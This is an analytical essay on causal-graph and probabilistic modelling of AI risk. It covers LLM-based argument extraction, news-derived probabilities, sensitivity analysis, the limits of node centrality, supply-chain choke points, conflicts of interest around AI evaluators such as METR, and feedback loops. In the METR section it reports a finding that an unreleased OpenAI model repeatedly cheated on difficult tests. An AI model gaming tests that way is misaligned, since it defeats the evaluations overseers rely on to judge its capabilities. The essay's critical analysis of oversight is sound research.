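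The estimates of time saved also vary. The thesis abstract mentions weeks of manual work and the chapter mentions days, while the only timed extractions took a few hours. Extraction in minutes would be a large improvement on any of these. But a language model can give different answers on different runs, so careful users would want several runs and a person to compare them.

Meyer's *Discussion* describes some of the system's failures. Given the statement that economic incentives make technical solutions to alignment insufficient, AMTAIR might extract one claim about incentives and another about alignment, and miss the connection. It also has trouble with unstated assumptions, nested conditions, and phrases such as "this approach" when the text has mentioned several approaches. A word like "significant" may mean 10 per cent in one text and 60 per cent in another. The chapter also proposes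 adversarial tests, including contradictory texts and texts written to imply false causes, but doesn't report running them.

Meyer replies that people rarely formalise arguments at all, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect network is usually no network. This is persuasive when a researcher wants to see which causes 50 papers all mention, but less so for a single influential argument like Carlsmith's, where the decisions that might depend on it would justify a few days of careful work. According to *AMTAIR*, some researchers began to use the outlines without any probabilities, which suggests that the first stage is currently the more useful one.

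### Probabilities from news reports

A modeller can count events instead of asking experts what they believe. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports of AI incidents from an archive run by the OECD. A user imports the reports, removes duplicates, and has a language model extract details such as the system, its purpose, the hazard and the people at risk. A person validates the results, and a script turns them into a model written in ProbLog, a programming language in which statements can have probabilities. The user then queries the model.

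To choose a language model for the extraction, Fumagalli and colleagues annotated 100 news items by hand and compared three small models on them. They selected gemma3 for its precision and the quality of its explanations. They describe the result as a proof of concept and acknowledge that biased news sources could distort its statistics.

For facial recognition, the model returns probabilities of 0.333 for "unacceptable" risk, 0.167 for "high", 0.167 for "limited" and 0.333 for "minimal", using the categories of the EU's AI Act. These are the shares of news reports about facial recognition that fall into each category, not the chances that a system will cause harm. A company could install thousands of harmless systems without changing these probabilities, because harmless systems seldom make the news.

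The decimals also don't show how much evidence there is. Either six reports or 600 could produce exactly these four shares. The sample program issues a warning when the share of "unacceptable" reports reaches 0.3. If there were only six reports, reclassifying one of the two "unacceptable" ones would cancel the warning.

The paper also reverses a conditional probability, which is an easy mistake to make. It defines the probability of a source given a target as the number of reports containing both, divided by the number containing the source, but that calculation gives the probability of the target given the source. Suppose poor training data appears in 50 reports and the rejection of a job applicant appears in ten, all of which also mention poor training data. The probability of poor data given a rejection is then 100 per cent, but the probability of a rejection given poor data is only 20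 per cent. A user who confused the two could badly overestimate how often poor data leads to rejected applicants.

Modellers could still combine counts like these with expert judgement in a larger model. The counts show which harms have already happened and which factors reporters mention together, but they can't supply probabilities for catastrophes that have never occurred.

### False precision

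Critics object that numbers such as 6.8 per cent make guesses look like measurements. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. The extraction test adds to this worry, because two careful readers of the same paper could be 30 points apart.

*Discussion* offers several replies. One is that describing risks in words hides disagreement, since two people who both call a risk "significant" may think they agree when one means 10 per cent and the other 60. Another is that the probabilities are conditional on a particular model's assumptions, so 5 per cent means "5 per cent if Carlsmith's assumptions hold". This is correct, but people can easily drop the condition when they quote the number elsewhere.

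The best reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. The next table shows the results of varying one number at a time in the four-node example. The ranges, like the original numbers, are invented.

| Probability varied | Range | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 0.4 to 0.8 | 8.4% to 13.1% | 5.5% to 8.2% | 2.9 to 5.0 |
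| Thorough testing under high pressure, with the rule | 0.4 to 0.9 | 10.7% | 9.5% to 5.0% | 1.2 to 5.7 |
| Harmful release, untested, high pressure | 0.10 to 0.40 | 6.5% to 19.1% | 5.0% to 10.4% | 1.5 to 8.7 |
| Harmful release, tested, low pressure | 0.01 to 0.04 | 10.4% to 11.4% | 6.5% to 7.5% | 4.0 to 3.8 |

The rule's estimated benefit depends heavily on the second number and hardly at all on the last, so the last doesn't need refining. If two readers of the same document put the probability of thorough testing under the rule at 0.7 and 0.4, a disagreement as large as the one in the extraction test, they would estimate the rule's benefit at 3.9 and 1.2 points. Research on whether developers comply with such rules would therefore be more useful than research on how often well-tested systems fail.

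But several numbers can be wrong at once. If the first three are all at the end of their ranges least favourable to the rule, the benefit is 0.7 points, and if they are all at the most favourable end, it is 17.0. Monte Carlo simulation is more informative. A program draws each uncertain number from its range thousands of times and reports the spread of results, which is only as reliable as the chosen ranges.

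Ranges show uncertainty better than single figures do, and modellers can report them in different ways. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale with six levels of detail. The fourth level is a single best estimate, such as 10.7 per cent. The top level is a family of curves, each showing how likely harms of different sizes are. The distance between the curves shows how far the sources of the estimates disagree. Touzet and colleagues also describe a scheme that sorts likelihoods into broad bands when historical data are scarce. Bands discourage people from arguing about decimals, but two nearly identical estimates can fall into different bands.

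How much the objection matters depends on how people use the result. Someone comparing two options only needs to know which is better, and the answer is often the same across the whole range. The objection matters more when the result is checked against a fixed limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare a developer's estimates with a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. If that level were 8 per cent, the example with the rule would pass at 6.8 per cent, but the table shows that changing a single uncertain number could raise the risk to 10.4 per cent. A developer would also have an obvious motive to choose a number that kept the estimate under the limit.

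Sensitivity analysis is also limited because varying the numbers does not test the graph's assumptions. The rule reduces the risk in every row of the table because the graph assumes that the rule acts only through testing, that it always makes thorough testing more likely, and that thorough testing always makes harmful release less likely. No numbers that respect those assumptions could make the rule harmful, so the agreement across rows is not strong support for the rule.

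Suppose instead that developers under high pressure respond to the rule with tests designed mainly to satisfy inspectors, so that the chance of a harmful release after "thorough" testing rises from 5 to 15 per cent. The modeller must then add an arrow from the rule to harmful release. The risk with the rule becomes 11.0 per cent, slightly higher than the 10.7 per cent without it. A modeller who varied only the numbers in the original tables would not have found this possibility, however wide the ranges.

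## Does a node's position show its influence?

Filling in probability tables is slow, and many readers of a graph take a shortcut. They look for the nodes with the most links and assume that these matter most. The Longterm Wiki's *Entity Relationship Graph* encourages the habit, because it ranks nodes by their number of connections and describes this number as a help in finding "key hub entities". These were the top ten in January 2026:

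| Links | Nodes with that many |
|---|---|
| 32 | Anthropic |
| 31 | Racing dynamics |
| 22 | OpenAI, alignment robustness |
| 20 | Deceptive alignment, interpretability |
| 19 | Compute governance |
| 18 | Concentration of power |
| 17 | Scalable oversight |
| 15 | Societal trust |

The graph's 295 links have 590 ends, and these ten nodes out of 150 hold 216 of those ends, or 37 per cent. They are much better connected than the rest, but whether they are also more influential depends on what influence means. Public health offers a usable definition. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* defines a person's influence in a network as the change in everyone's outcomes when somebody acts on that person to a fixed extent. A node's degree, or number of links, does not directly measure this, so at best it could be a proxy.

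### What the ranking counts

A node's degree is the number of relations that somebody has entered for it. One data record in the Longterm Wiki, apparently for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and biological risk among its related entries. Each entry consists of an identifier and a type, such as "organization" or "risk", so a reader can't tell from the entry whether METR tests Anthropic, receives something from it or criticises it.

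Anthropic's 32 links may therefore mix funders, products and research agendas, while the 31 for racing dynamics may mix causes, effects and proposals to stop the racing. The totals count different things, so the difference between them means very little. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* raises a similar problem with networks of psychiatric symptoms. Centrality measures treat nodes as interchangeable, but insomnia and suicidality, both symptoms of depression, mean very different things for a patient, and a company has even less in common with a risk factor.

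Degree also depends on what the builders paid attention to. Anthropic publishes a lot about safety, so an editor or a language model has many relations to enter, and an equally important company that published nothing would probably have fewer links. Simulations in *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) suggest that centrality scores generally hold up better when the missing nodes come from one part of a network than when they are scattered. This is only mildly reassuring for the wiki, whose gaps are concentrated in debates and possible futures, because those nodes are present and lack only their links. Even a score that holds up when data is missing can be a poor guide to influence.

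Gooen told the reader who objected to seeing governance as a subcomponent, among other things, that he had not meant his diagram of root factors and outcomes to flag which nodes are most important. On this account, a node's level reflects how much detail the person drawing the diagram wanted to show. That is a sensible answer, but it doesn't fit well with the wiki's advice to look for hubs.

### Degree in the small example

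The four-node network with probability tables makes it possible to compare degree with influence directly. Without the testing rule, the risk of a harmful release is 10.7 per cent. If someone sets testing to thorough for every developer, pressure stays high with probability 0.6, and the risk becomes

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038

If someone instead sets pressure to low, developers test thoroughly 80 per cent of the time, and the risk becomes

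0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

| Change | Links of the node in the six-node graph | Risk afterwards | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set testing to thorough | 5 | 3.8% | 6.9 |
| Set pressure to low | 2 | 3.6% | 7.1 |
| Put the testing rule in force | 1 | 6.8% | 3.9 |

Pressure, with two links, has slightly more influence than testing, with five. Testing scores highly on degree because four of its links are incoming, and these show what affects testing but little about what testing affects. Counting only outgoing links, as Cremer and Whittlestone did in their search for warning signs, gives pressure 2 and testing 1. This happens to rank the two correctly, but it also gives the developer the same score as pressure, based only on a funding link and a link showing who carries out the tests.

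No method of counting links can correctly rank nodes by influence in every case, because the ranking depends on the probabilities. Suppose the chance of a harmful release after poor testing under low pressure were 15 per cent instead of 10. Setting pressure to low would then leave a risk of 4.6 per cent, while setting testing to thorough would still leave 3.8. Testing would become the more influential node, even though the links had not changed.

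The table also compares changes that aren't equally feasible. A government can enact a testing rule, but nobody can simply end competition between developers. A funder would want to know what a given sum could achieve at each node, which neither the degree nor the calculated effect measures.

### Observed and causal differences, calculated

An analyst who distrusts the graph might compare developers' records instead. With the same probabilities, testing is thorough in half of the cases. Harmful releases follow in 3.1 per cent of those cases (0.0154 ÷ 0.5) and in 18.4 per cent of the others (0.0920 ÷ 0.5). The next table compares these figures with the results of making testing thorough for every developer or for none.

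| | Thorough testing | Poor testing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk when testing is observed | 3.1% | 18.4% | 15.3 |
| Risk when someone sets testing | 3.8% | 16.0% | 12.2 |
| Share under high pressure, observed | 36% | 84% | |
| Share under high pressure, set | 60% | 60% | |

The observed difference overstates the effect of testing by about a quarter because it also includes the effect of low pressure. As the last two rows show, developers that test thoroughly are mostly under low pressure. This is called confounding, where a third variable, here pressure, affects both the supposed cause and its supposed effect.

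An analyst who has recorded the pressure on each developer can correct for it. Thorough testing lowers the risk by 15 percentage points under high pressure, from 20 to 5 per cent, and by 8 points under low pressure. Since 60 per cent of developers are under high pressure and 40 per cent under low, the causal difference is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 8, or 12.2 points. The graph is useful here because the two arrows out of pressure show which variable to record, which has nothing to do with degree.

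The figures for pressure need no correction. The risk of harmful release is 15.5 per cent under high pressure and 3.6 per cent under low pressure, whether someone observes the pressure or sets it, because no arrow in the graph leads into pressure. This does not hold if the builder has left out a common cause of pressure and harmful release.

### Simulations of larger graphs

One small example could be a fluke. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, simulated thousands of causal networks in which they knew the true effects. The networks were random, with 10 to 50 nodes and no loops. They followed four common patterns, including one in which a few nodes have most of the links and another in which nodes mainly link to others nearby. Each node's value was a weighted sum of its parents' values plus random noise.

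Dablander and Hinne generated 5,000 observations from each diagram, then used a standard statistical method to estimate a network from these observations alone. The estimated network has no arrowheads. It links two variables if they remain associated after the method accounts for all the others. They repeated this procedure 500 times for each combination of pattern, size and density.

They scored the nodes of the estimated networks on degree and four other centrality measures. Strength is the sum of the weights of a node's links. Closeness is higher when a node has short paths to the others, and betweenness is higher when many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. Eigenvector centrality is higher when a node is linked to nodes that are themselves central. To measure a node's true influence, they removed all of its outgoing arrows from the original diagram and calculated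 how much the joint probabilities of the variables changed.

The average correlation between the centrality ranking and the causal ranking was between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In graphs with 30 or more nodes, the correlation fell as the links became denser and eventually turned negative for most measures. In most combinations, the node with the highest centrality score was no more likely to be the most influential than one picked at random. Eigenvector centrality was the exception. It followed the causal ranking fairly well and did better as density increased.

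The missing arrowheads explain much of this. In the six-node graph, pressure and harmful release are each linked only to testing and to each other. Any measure that ignores arrowheads, including eigenvector centrality, therefore gives them the same score, although pressure affects two other nodes and harmful release affects none. Estimating a network from data also adds links between causes of the same effect. If an analyst knows that a developer tested thoroughly, learning that a rule required the testing makes it less likely that low pressure was the reason. The estimated network would therefore link the rule to pressure, although neither affects the other. Dablander and Hinne think these extra links favour nodes at the end of causal chains over those at the start.

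Most AI safety graphs differ from the simulated ones in ways that could make a node's position a better or worse guide to its influence. People draw them by hand or extract them from text, so a careful builder can keep the direction of each link. The wiki's graph is also much sparser than any in the simulations, and Dablander and Hinne expect the bias towards the ends of chains to fade in sparse networks. But every link in the simulations came from a causal relation, which is not true of the wiki. The simulations also leave out feedback, and the success of eigenvector centrality depended on their assumptions, since it lost its steep positive trend when the true effects averaged zero instead of being mostly positive. The wiki's ranking may well be better than chance, but nobody seems to have tested it.

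More sophisticated centrality measures still need to be checked. According to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), researchers have proposed hundreds of measures and add more than forty a year, but have systematically validated only a few, and no single measure captures importance in every setting. *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2025) tests how well a selection of them identify the most influential node and the most influential group of nodes in a standard model of how infections spread. A measure that does well on that test might suit a study of how rumours about AI companies spread, but it would need a separate test before anyone used it to decide which safety work to fund.

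### Whether structure alone can show what controls a system

Some network scientists have gone further than claiming that hubs matter. In 2011, Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied structural controllability theory to networks from many fields. The theory uses only the arrows to find the smallest set of "driver" nodes from which an outside controller could steer the whole system into any state. It traces chains of control by assuming that, outside loops, a node can control at most one of its neighbours. *Control of complex systems with generalized embedding and empirical dynamic modeling* summarises their finding that sparse, uneven networks need many driver nodes and dense, even ones need few. If the theory worked for AI safety, a funder could find the points of control on a map without knowing how any node responds to the others.

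Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested this theory and a related method, which assumes that a node can control all of its neighbours at once but nothing beyond them. They used Boolean networks, in which each node is either on or off and a logical rule sets its next state from the states of the nodes that point to it. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every state and identify the nodes that actually control each network.

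One of the test graphs has three nodes. The first points to the second and third, and the second also points to the third, the same arrangement as pressure, testing and harmful release. Both methods predict that the first node fully controls the other two, but it does so in only eight of the 64 possible ways to assign logical rules to the graph. In 20 of the 64, every arrow has an effect. The methods should work best in these cases, but the first node has full control in only four of them.

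The methods also failed on models of real cells. In a model of 17 genes and proteins in the fruit fly, controlling three nodes is enough to move the system from any of its stable patterns to any other. Structural controllability picked several sets of four nodes, each containing those three and a redundant fourth. It predicted that each set would give complete control over the system, but none did. In a 12-node model of yeast cell division, it picked a single node, but controlling that node could bring the system to only about a fifth of its stable patterns on average. Three sets of four nodes could each bring the system to all of them, but neither method found any of these sets.

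One reason is that an arrow can be correct and still make no difference under some conditions. If a strictly enforced rule already made every developer test thoroughly, the evaluator would have no further effect on testing. The arrow from the evaluator to testing would stay on the graph, and a method based only on arrows would still count it.

Reducing harmful releases need not involve steering the system into every possible state, so full control is too high a standard for that goal. Gates and Rocha allow for this by also measuring movement between stable patterns. A fairer objection is that cells and AI companies have little in common, but the failure in the three-node graph didn't depend on biology, and a larger graph of companies contains many such triangles.

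Others had reached similar conclusions by a different route. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, argued that under the theory a single control input is enough for most real networks, and that the number of inputs depends on how each node behaves by itself, so it can't be determined from the pattern of links. Liu and Barabási's later review, *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), lists three requirements for control that are close to what the critics wanted: an accurate map, a quantitative description of how each component changes over time, and some means of acting on chosen components.

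Zañudo and colleagues still defend a structural approach, but with a narrower aim, in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016). They try to steer a system into one of the patterns it could settle into anyway, rather than into any possible state. For a broad class of systems, they can use structure alone to find a set of nodes that, when overridden, is enough to do this. These nodes together interrupt every feedback loop, and they may not be the ones with the most links. The method needs a map that shows all the loops, and the wiki's causal diagrams show none. The dispute over the original theory has continued. *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* supports the critics, arguing that linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, behave much more simply than most real ones.

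### Suppliers

Links between actors sometimes support a firmer conclusion. If a product can't run without a component that only one company supplies, we can conclude that removing that company would stop the product, without estimating any probabilities.

In *AI Supply Chains*, Cen (2025) described a graph that she and her colleagues at Stanford were building to find such companies, which she calls choke points. Its links record flows of models, data, computing power, money and staff. For example, a user can click the link between the developer Mistral and Google Cloud to see that Mistral uses Google's infrastructure, then open the articles or filings from which the team inferred this.

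The team uses only public sources, such as company filings with the US financial regulator, press releases and academic papers, and sorts them with the help of a language model. It chose this restriction to show what outsiders cannot find out. Many contracts have confidentiality clauses, and Cen reports that a company may disclose one thing in a press release and another in a filing. A company that looks like a sole supplier may therefore have a hidden competitor, and two products that look independent may share a hidden supplier.

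Even with complete information, a supplier's number of customers doesn't show whether it is a choke point. A supplier whose 30 customers could all switch to a rival within a day has a higher degree than one whose three customers would need two years, but losing the second would do more lasting damage. The graph also has to show whether suppliers are alternatives to each other. A chatbot that can run on either of two cloud services has two incoming links, and so does one that needs both a cloud service and a licensed model, but only the second fails when one supplier disappears.

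A dependency would also appear as a supply link whether a system needed it only during development or still needs it to run. Stable Diffusion's developers used the LAION-5B dataset in training, so withdrawing the dataset today wouldn't stop the copies of the model that already exist. Switching off the computers behind an online service would stop the service at once.

Cen said the graph could reveal choke points but reported no test of what happens when a supplier is gone. Service outages could provide one. When a cloud provider goes down for a few hours, the products that the graph shows depending on it should stop working, and anyone can check which of them did.

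A company's power to stop a product is also different from the power to make it safer. Removing the developer from the six-node graph would end the testing, but it would also leave no product to release.

### Funders, staff and evaluators

Funding and staff links are weaker evidence because they show only access. A donor can usually get a meeting with the head of an organisation it supports, and a former employee of an AI company knows whom to call there. Neither fact shows that the link changed any decision. In the recent dispute over METR, for example, critics have drawn incompatible conclusions from many of the same links.

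Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes the field as a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power. Investors in AI companies also support the organisations that assess those companies. The foundation, which opposes what it calls the censorship industry, worries that unelected experts will end up deciding what AI systems may say. As evidence, it points to people who once worked on disinformation and to METR's collaboration with RAND, a research institute that it says gets more than half its funding from the US government.

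People who define a danger do gain something when others appoint them to guard against it, even if no one is dishonest. But the individual links are not enough to support the argument. RAND (2024) describes its work with METR as a joint project to develop tests of AI systems, with about $38 million from The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. The link is real, but because donors funded the project, it is not evidence that the government directs METR. Another of the foundation's examples is Aviv Ovadya, who suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's posts in 2021 and joined an OpenAI advisory committee on grants in 2023. His committee role shows that OpenAI wanted his advice about the grants. Showing that he influenced its models would require finding a decision that changed because of him.

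Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, traced a longer path. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he argued that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos did not verify this. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that his organisation had not received the shares. These replies dispute parts of the path, but a foundation that holds shares in a company still has more to give away if the company does well. For this to affect METR's reports, the foundation would have to care enough to put pressure on METR, and METR would have to give in.

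METR says that it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to employee donations within limits, for example if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. A graph without dates would merge the two policies. It would probably also miss the free access, which is arguably the more important dependence, since an evaluator can replace a donor more easily than it can replace the model it is supposed to test.

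Some critics think the influence runs almost entirely from the company to the evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. It cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that ordinary auditors would have to recuse themselves over weaker ties. A line between METR and Anthropic is compatible both with Gyges's view that evaluators have hardly any power over AI companies and with the Foundation for Freedom Online's fear that they will have too much.

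The terms of an arrangement between two actors are better evidence of influence than the line connecting them in a graph. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data. The lack of a general veto is evidence that Anthropic doesn't control what METR publishes, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about who can end the arrangement.

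An evaluator's publications are also evidence of who influences it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* mentions a METR finding that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests. An organisation that OpenAI controlled would have been less likely to report this, so the report is evidence against the view that OpenAI has simply captured METR. This evidence is weak, because outsiders don't know what else METR might have reported.

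Influence in the other direction is equally hard to establish. In the forum discussion *Hot take the AI safety movement is way too sectarian*, one commenter asserts that METR has influenced the big AI companies, and another asks whether there is evidence of more than a nominal effect. METR points out that many developers have adopted policies that build on its idea of scaling safeguards to measured capabilities. This is better evidence than a link because it identifies a change in what companies did and a plausible source for it, but it doesn't show whether they would have written similar policies anyway.

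A single well-documented event can show more about influence than many links. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an early institute for AI risk, introduced DeepMind's founders to his main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. The introduction would add one link to a graph, just as a shared conference panel would. The sequence of events makes it likely that this link mattered, although DeepMind might have found another investor without it.

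### Conflicts of interest

Funding and staff links are relevant even before anyone proves influence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) drew a graph of AI companies, charities and the organisations that evaluate AI, and gave sources for the connections. A simplified version shows billionaires investing in the companies and funding the charities, charities setting up evaluators, and staff moving among all of them. He used AI heavily to make the graphs, says they are not exhaustive and invites corrections.

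Bak-Coleman distinguishes actual influence from apparent influence and argues that evaluators need the public to see them as independent. He quotes METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He then asks readers to imagine the same structure with oil companies, a charity for oil interests and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Many people would trust that evaluator less even without proof that anyone had altered a report.

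Conflict-of-interest rules deal with links because influence is so hard to detect. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case whether or not the shares would have affected the verdict. In the same way, a graph of who funds and employs whom can be enough to justify disclosure, or a second opinion from an evaluator without those ties. It can't show that a particular report is wrong. A long chain of links also deserves less weight than a direct payment, since in a small field almost everyone is a few steps from everyone else.

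Comparing the reports of evaluators with and without such ties could help detect actual influence, but this comparison can also be confounded. If evaluators with ties to a company's investors wrote milder reports, the money might have influenced them, or the investors might have chosen to support people who already thought well of the company. A fairer test would give an evaluator with ties and one without them the same access to the same models, and have each write its conclusions before seeing the other's. Board minutes, report drafts and records of who can end a grant or veto a publication would help explain any difference.

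### How to test a particular graph

If a graph has causal arrows and probability tables, people can calculate each node's influence on a chosen outcome without using its degree, though the result is only as accurate as the arrows and probabilities. To do this for a graph like the wiki's, someone would first have to separate the kinds of link and name the outcome that matters, such as how thoroughly developers test their models.

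A researcher could then collect perhaps 40 past changes at different nodes, such as a new law, the loss of a major funder or a company's decision to delay a model. The sample should include changes at obscure nodes, because those at well-known ones such as Anthropic are easier to remember. People who had not seen the graph would estimate how much each change affected testing by comparing the developers it reached with similar ones it didn't. If changes at highly connected nodes usually had larger effects than changes of similar size elsewhere, degree would be a reasonable shortcut for that graph and that outcome. If they didn't, the wiki should drop its claim about key hubs and present the ranking as a list of its most cross-referenced pages.

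## Can fixed arrows represent feedback and reacting actors?

In the four-node example, an arrow runs from pressure to testing but none runs back, although a company that cuts its tests also puts pressure on its rivals. Convergence Analysis chose to leave feedback out of its diagrams, whereas a Bayesian network cannot include it.

### Why a Bayesian network can't contain a loop

In a Bayesian network, the products of the table entries for all possible combinations have to add up to 1, and a loop can break this. Suppose a modeller adds an arrow from testing back to pressure, so that pressure is high with probability 0.4 after thorough testing and 0.8 after poor testing. Without the rule, developers still test thoroughly with probability 0.3 under high pressure and 0.8 under low pressure. The products for the four combinations of pressure and testing then add up to 1.2.

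| Pressure | Thorough testing | Product |
|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| High | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Low | yes | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Low | no | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.20 |

These products add up to 120 per cent, so they can't be probabilities. Dividing each by 1.2 would bring the total to 100 per cent, but testing would then be thorough in only 18 per cent of high-pressure cases, not the 30 per cent given in the table.

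The usual remedy is to make a copy of each node for each time step. This year's pressure affects this year's testing, which affects next year's pressure. All the arrows between years point forward in time, so no path returns to its starting node. With the numbers above and no rule, the probability of high pressure is 60 per cent every year, and the risk of a harmful release stays at 10.7 per cent. The next table shows what happens if the rule comes into force in year 1.

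| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 60.0% | 48.8% | 47.9% | 47.8% |
| Thorough testing | 78.0% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Harmful release | 6.8% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The rule eventually removes 4.7 points of risk, compared with 3.9 in the version without feedback.

Repeating the network for each year requires more probabilities. The original network needs ten, and each further year adds another ten, so a five-year model needs 50. If this year's pressure also depends on last year's, which seems likely, the number rises to 58. A modeller needs only 12 if they use the same tables every year and leave out the arrow from last year's pressure to this year's, but this assumes that developers in the fifth year react exactly as they did in the first. Yearly steps also mean that a rival's response within a week of a launch has to be represented inside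 a single year, where loops are still forbidden.

### How much a loop amplifies an effect

When effects are proportional to causes, there is a shortcut:

total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − loop gain)

The loop gain is the share of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop, and it equals the product of the links' strengths. With the rule in force, high pressure lowers the probability of thorough testing by 20 points, and thorough testing lowers the probability of high pressure the next year by 40 points, so the gain is (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.08. The rule directly raises thorough testing by 28 points, from 50 to 78 per cent. Dividing 28 by 1 − 0.08 gives a long-run rise of 30.4 points, which matches the 80.4 per cent in the table.

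The formula works because a change of size d returns as g × d after one trip around the loop, where g is the gain, then as g² × d after the next, and so on. If these amounts shrink, they and the original change add up to d ÷ (1 − g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the direct effect, and a gain of −0.5 cuts it to two thirds. At a gain of 1 or above, the returning amounts don't shrink, so the total has no limit and the formula fails. For a gain of 2, the formula would wrongly give a total effect of −d.

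It is also hard to estimate the gain of a strong feedback loop accurately enough to predict its total effect. A gain of 0.8 multiplies the direct effect by five and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, so a fairly small error in the gain can double the estimated total effect. There don't seem to be any measurements of the gain for the race between AI developers.

### When the signs disagree

The loop in the example makes the rule more effective, but a rule could also increase the pressure on developers. If it covered only one country, a company there might spend months on tests while its foreign rivals kept working, and then rush its other work. We can represent this by replacing the arrow from testing back to pressure with one from the rule to pressure, which raises the probability of high pressure from 0.6 to 0.9. The table compares the original rule with a weaker one.

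| | No rule | Original rule | Weaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing under high pressure | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Thorough testing under low pressure | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Risk if the rule doesn't affect pressure | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Risk if the rule raises pressure | n/a | 8.8% | 12.9% |

The original rule loses about half of its benefit. The weaker rule does more harm than good, since 12.9 per cent is above the 10.7 per cent without any rule. The two rules have the same arrows and signs, so nobody could distinguish them using the graph.

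The original rule would still lower the risk, to 9.5 per cent, even if every developer were under high pressure. The weaker rule raises the risk once the probability of high pressure exceeds about 0.7.

Three paths now lead from the rule to harmful release. The original path, through testing, lowers the risk, while the two through pressure raise it. The number of paths in each direction doesn't determine the net effect, because one strong path can outweigh two weak ones.

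The ecologist Richard Levins addressed this problem in 1974 with loop analysis, which uses only the signs of the links to predict whether each part of a system will increase or decrease after a lasting change, assuming that the system settles down again. If all the relevant paths and loops push the same way, the prediction holds whatever their strengths. If they don't, the answer is ambiguous, and the method shows which strengths someone would have to compare. For the testing rule, these are the benefit from testing and the harm from pressure. A funder would like a more definite answer, but a graph with only the path that supports the rule would leave out the harm.

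### Causal loop diagrams

People who expect feedback often draw causal loop diagrams, in which arrows have signs and the loops matter most. A loop whose signs multiply to a plus, like the one between pressure and testing, is reinforcing and amplifies any change, while a loop whose signs multiply to a minus is balancing and resists change. The Systems Thinker, a publication about this way of analysing problems, recommends the diagrams for recording hypotheses quickly, drawing out a team's beliefs and communicating feedback. These modest uses do not include forecasting.

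Choosing whether an arrow is positive or negative can be difficult even without feedback loops. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* gives the example of price and revenue. A higher price brings in more money per unit but usually reduces the number of units sold, so a single arrow from price to revenue has no correct sign. The diagram should show the two effects as separate paths.

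George Richardson, a specialist in system dynamics, made a more basic criticism in 1986. People read a plus sign as "more of this gives more of that, and less gives less", but the second half is false for anything that accumulates. If companies release five downloadable models a month instead of ten, the number in circulation still rises, because nobody can recall the existing copies. A reader could take the plus sign to mean that slower releases would shrink the supply of dangerous models, when they would only slow its growth. It is safer to read the arrow as "releases add to the number in circulation".

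In 2023, Losi published an early application to AI, a map of feedback loops in regulation that Koessler and Schuett reproduce. One of its arrows shows ineffective regulation reducing support for new regulation. If this is right, a government that starts with a weak rule and hopes to strengthen it later may lose the support it needs. However, an accident under a weak rule could also make people demand a stronger one. The map is useful for raising this question, but answering it would take evidence about how people responded to earlier regulatory failures.

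### Simulating AI governance

A system dynamics model goes further by calculating the effects of the loops over time. It has stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which increase or reduce them. A program computes how the stocks change, and users can adjust the settings to see how the results differ.

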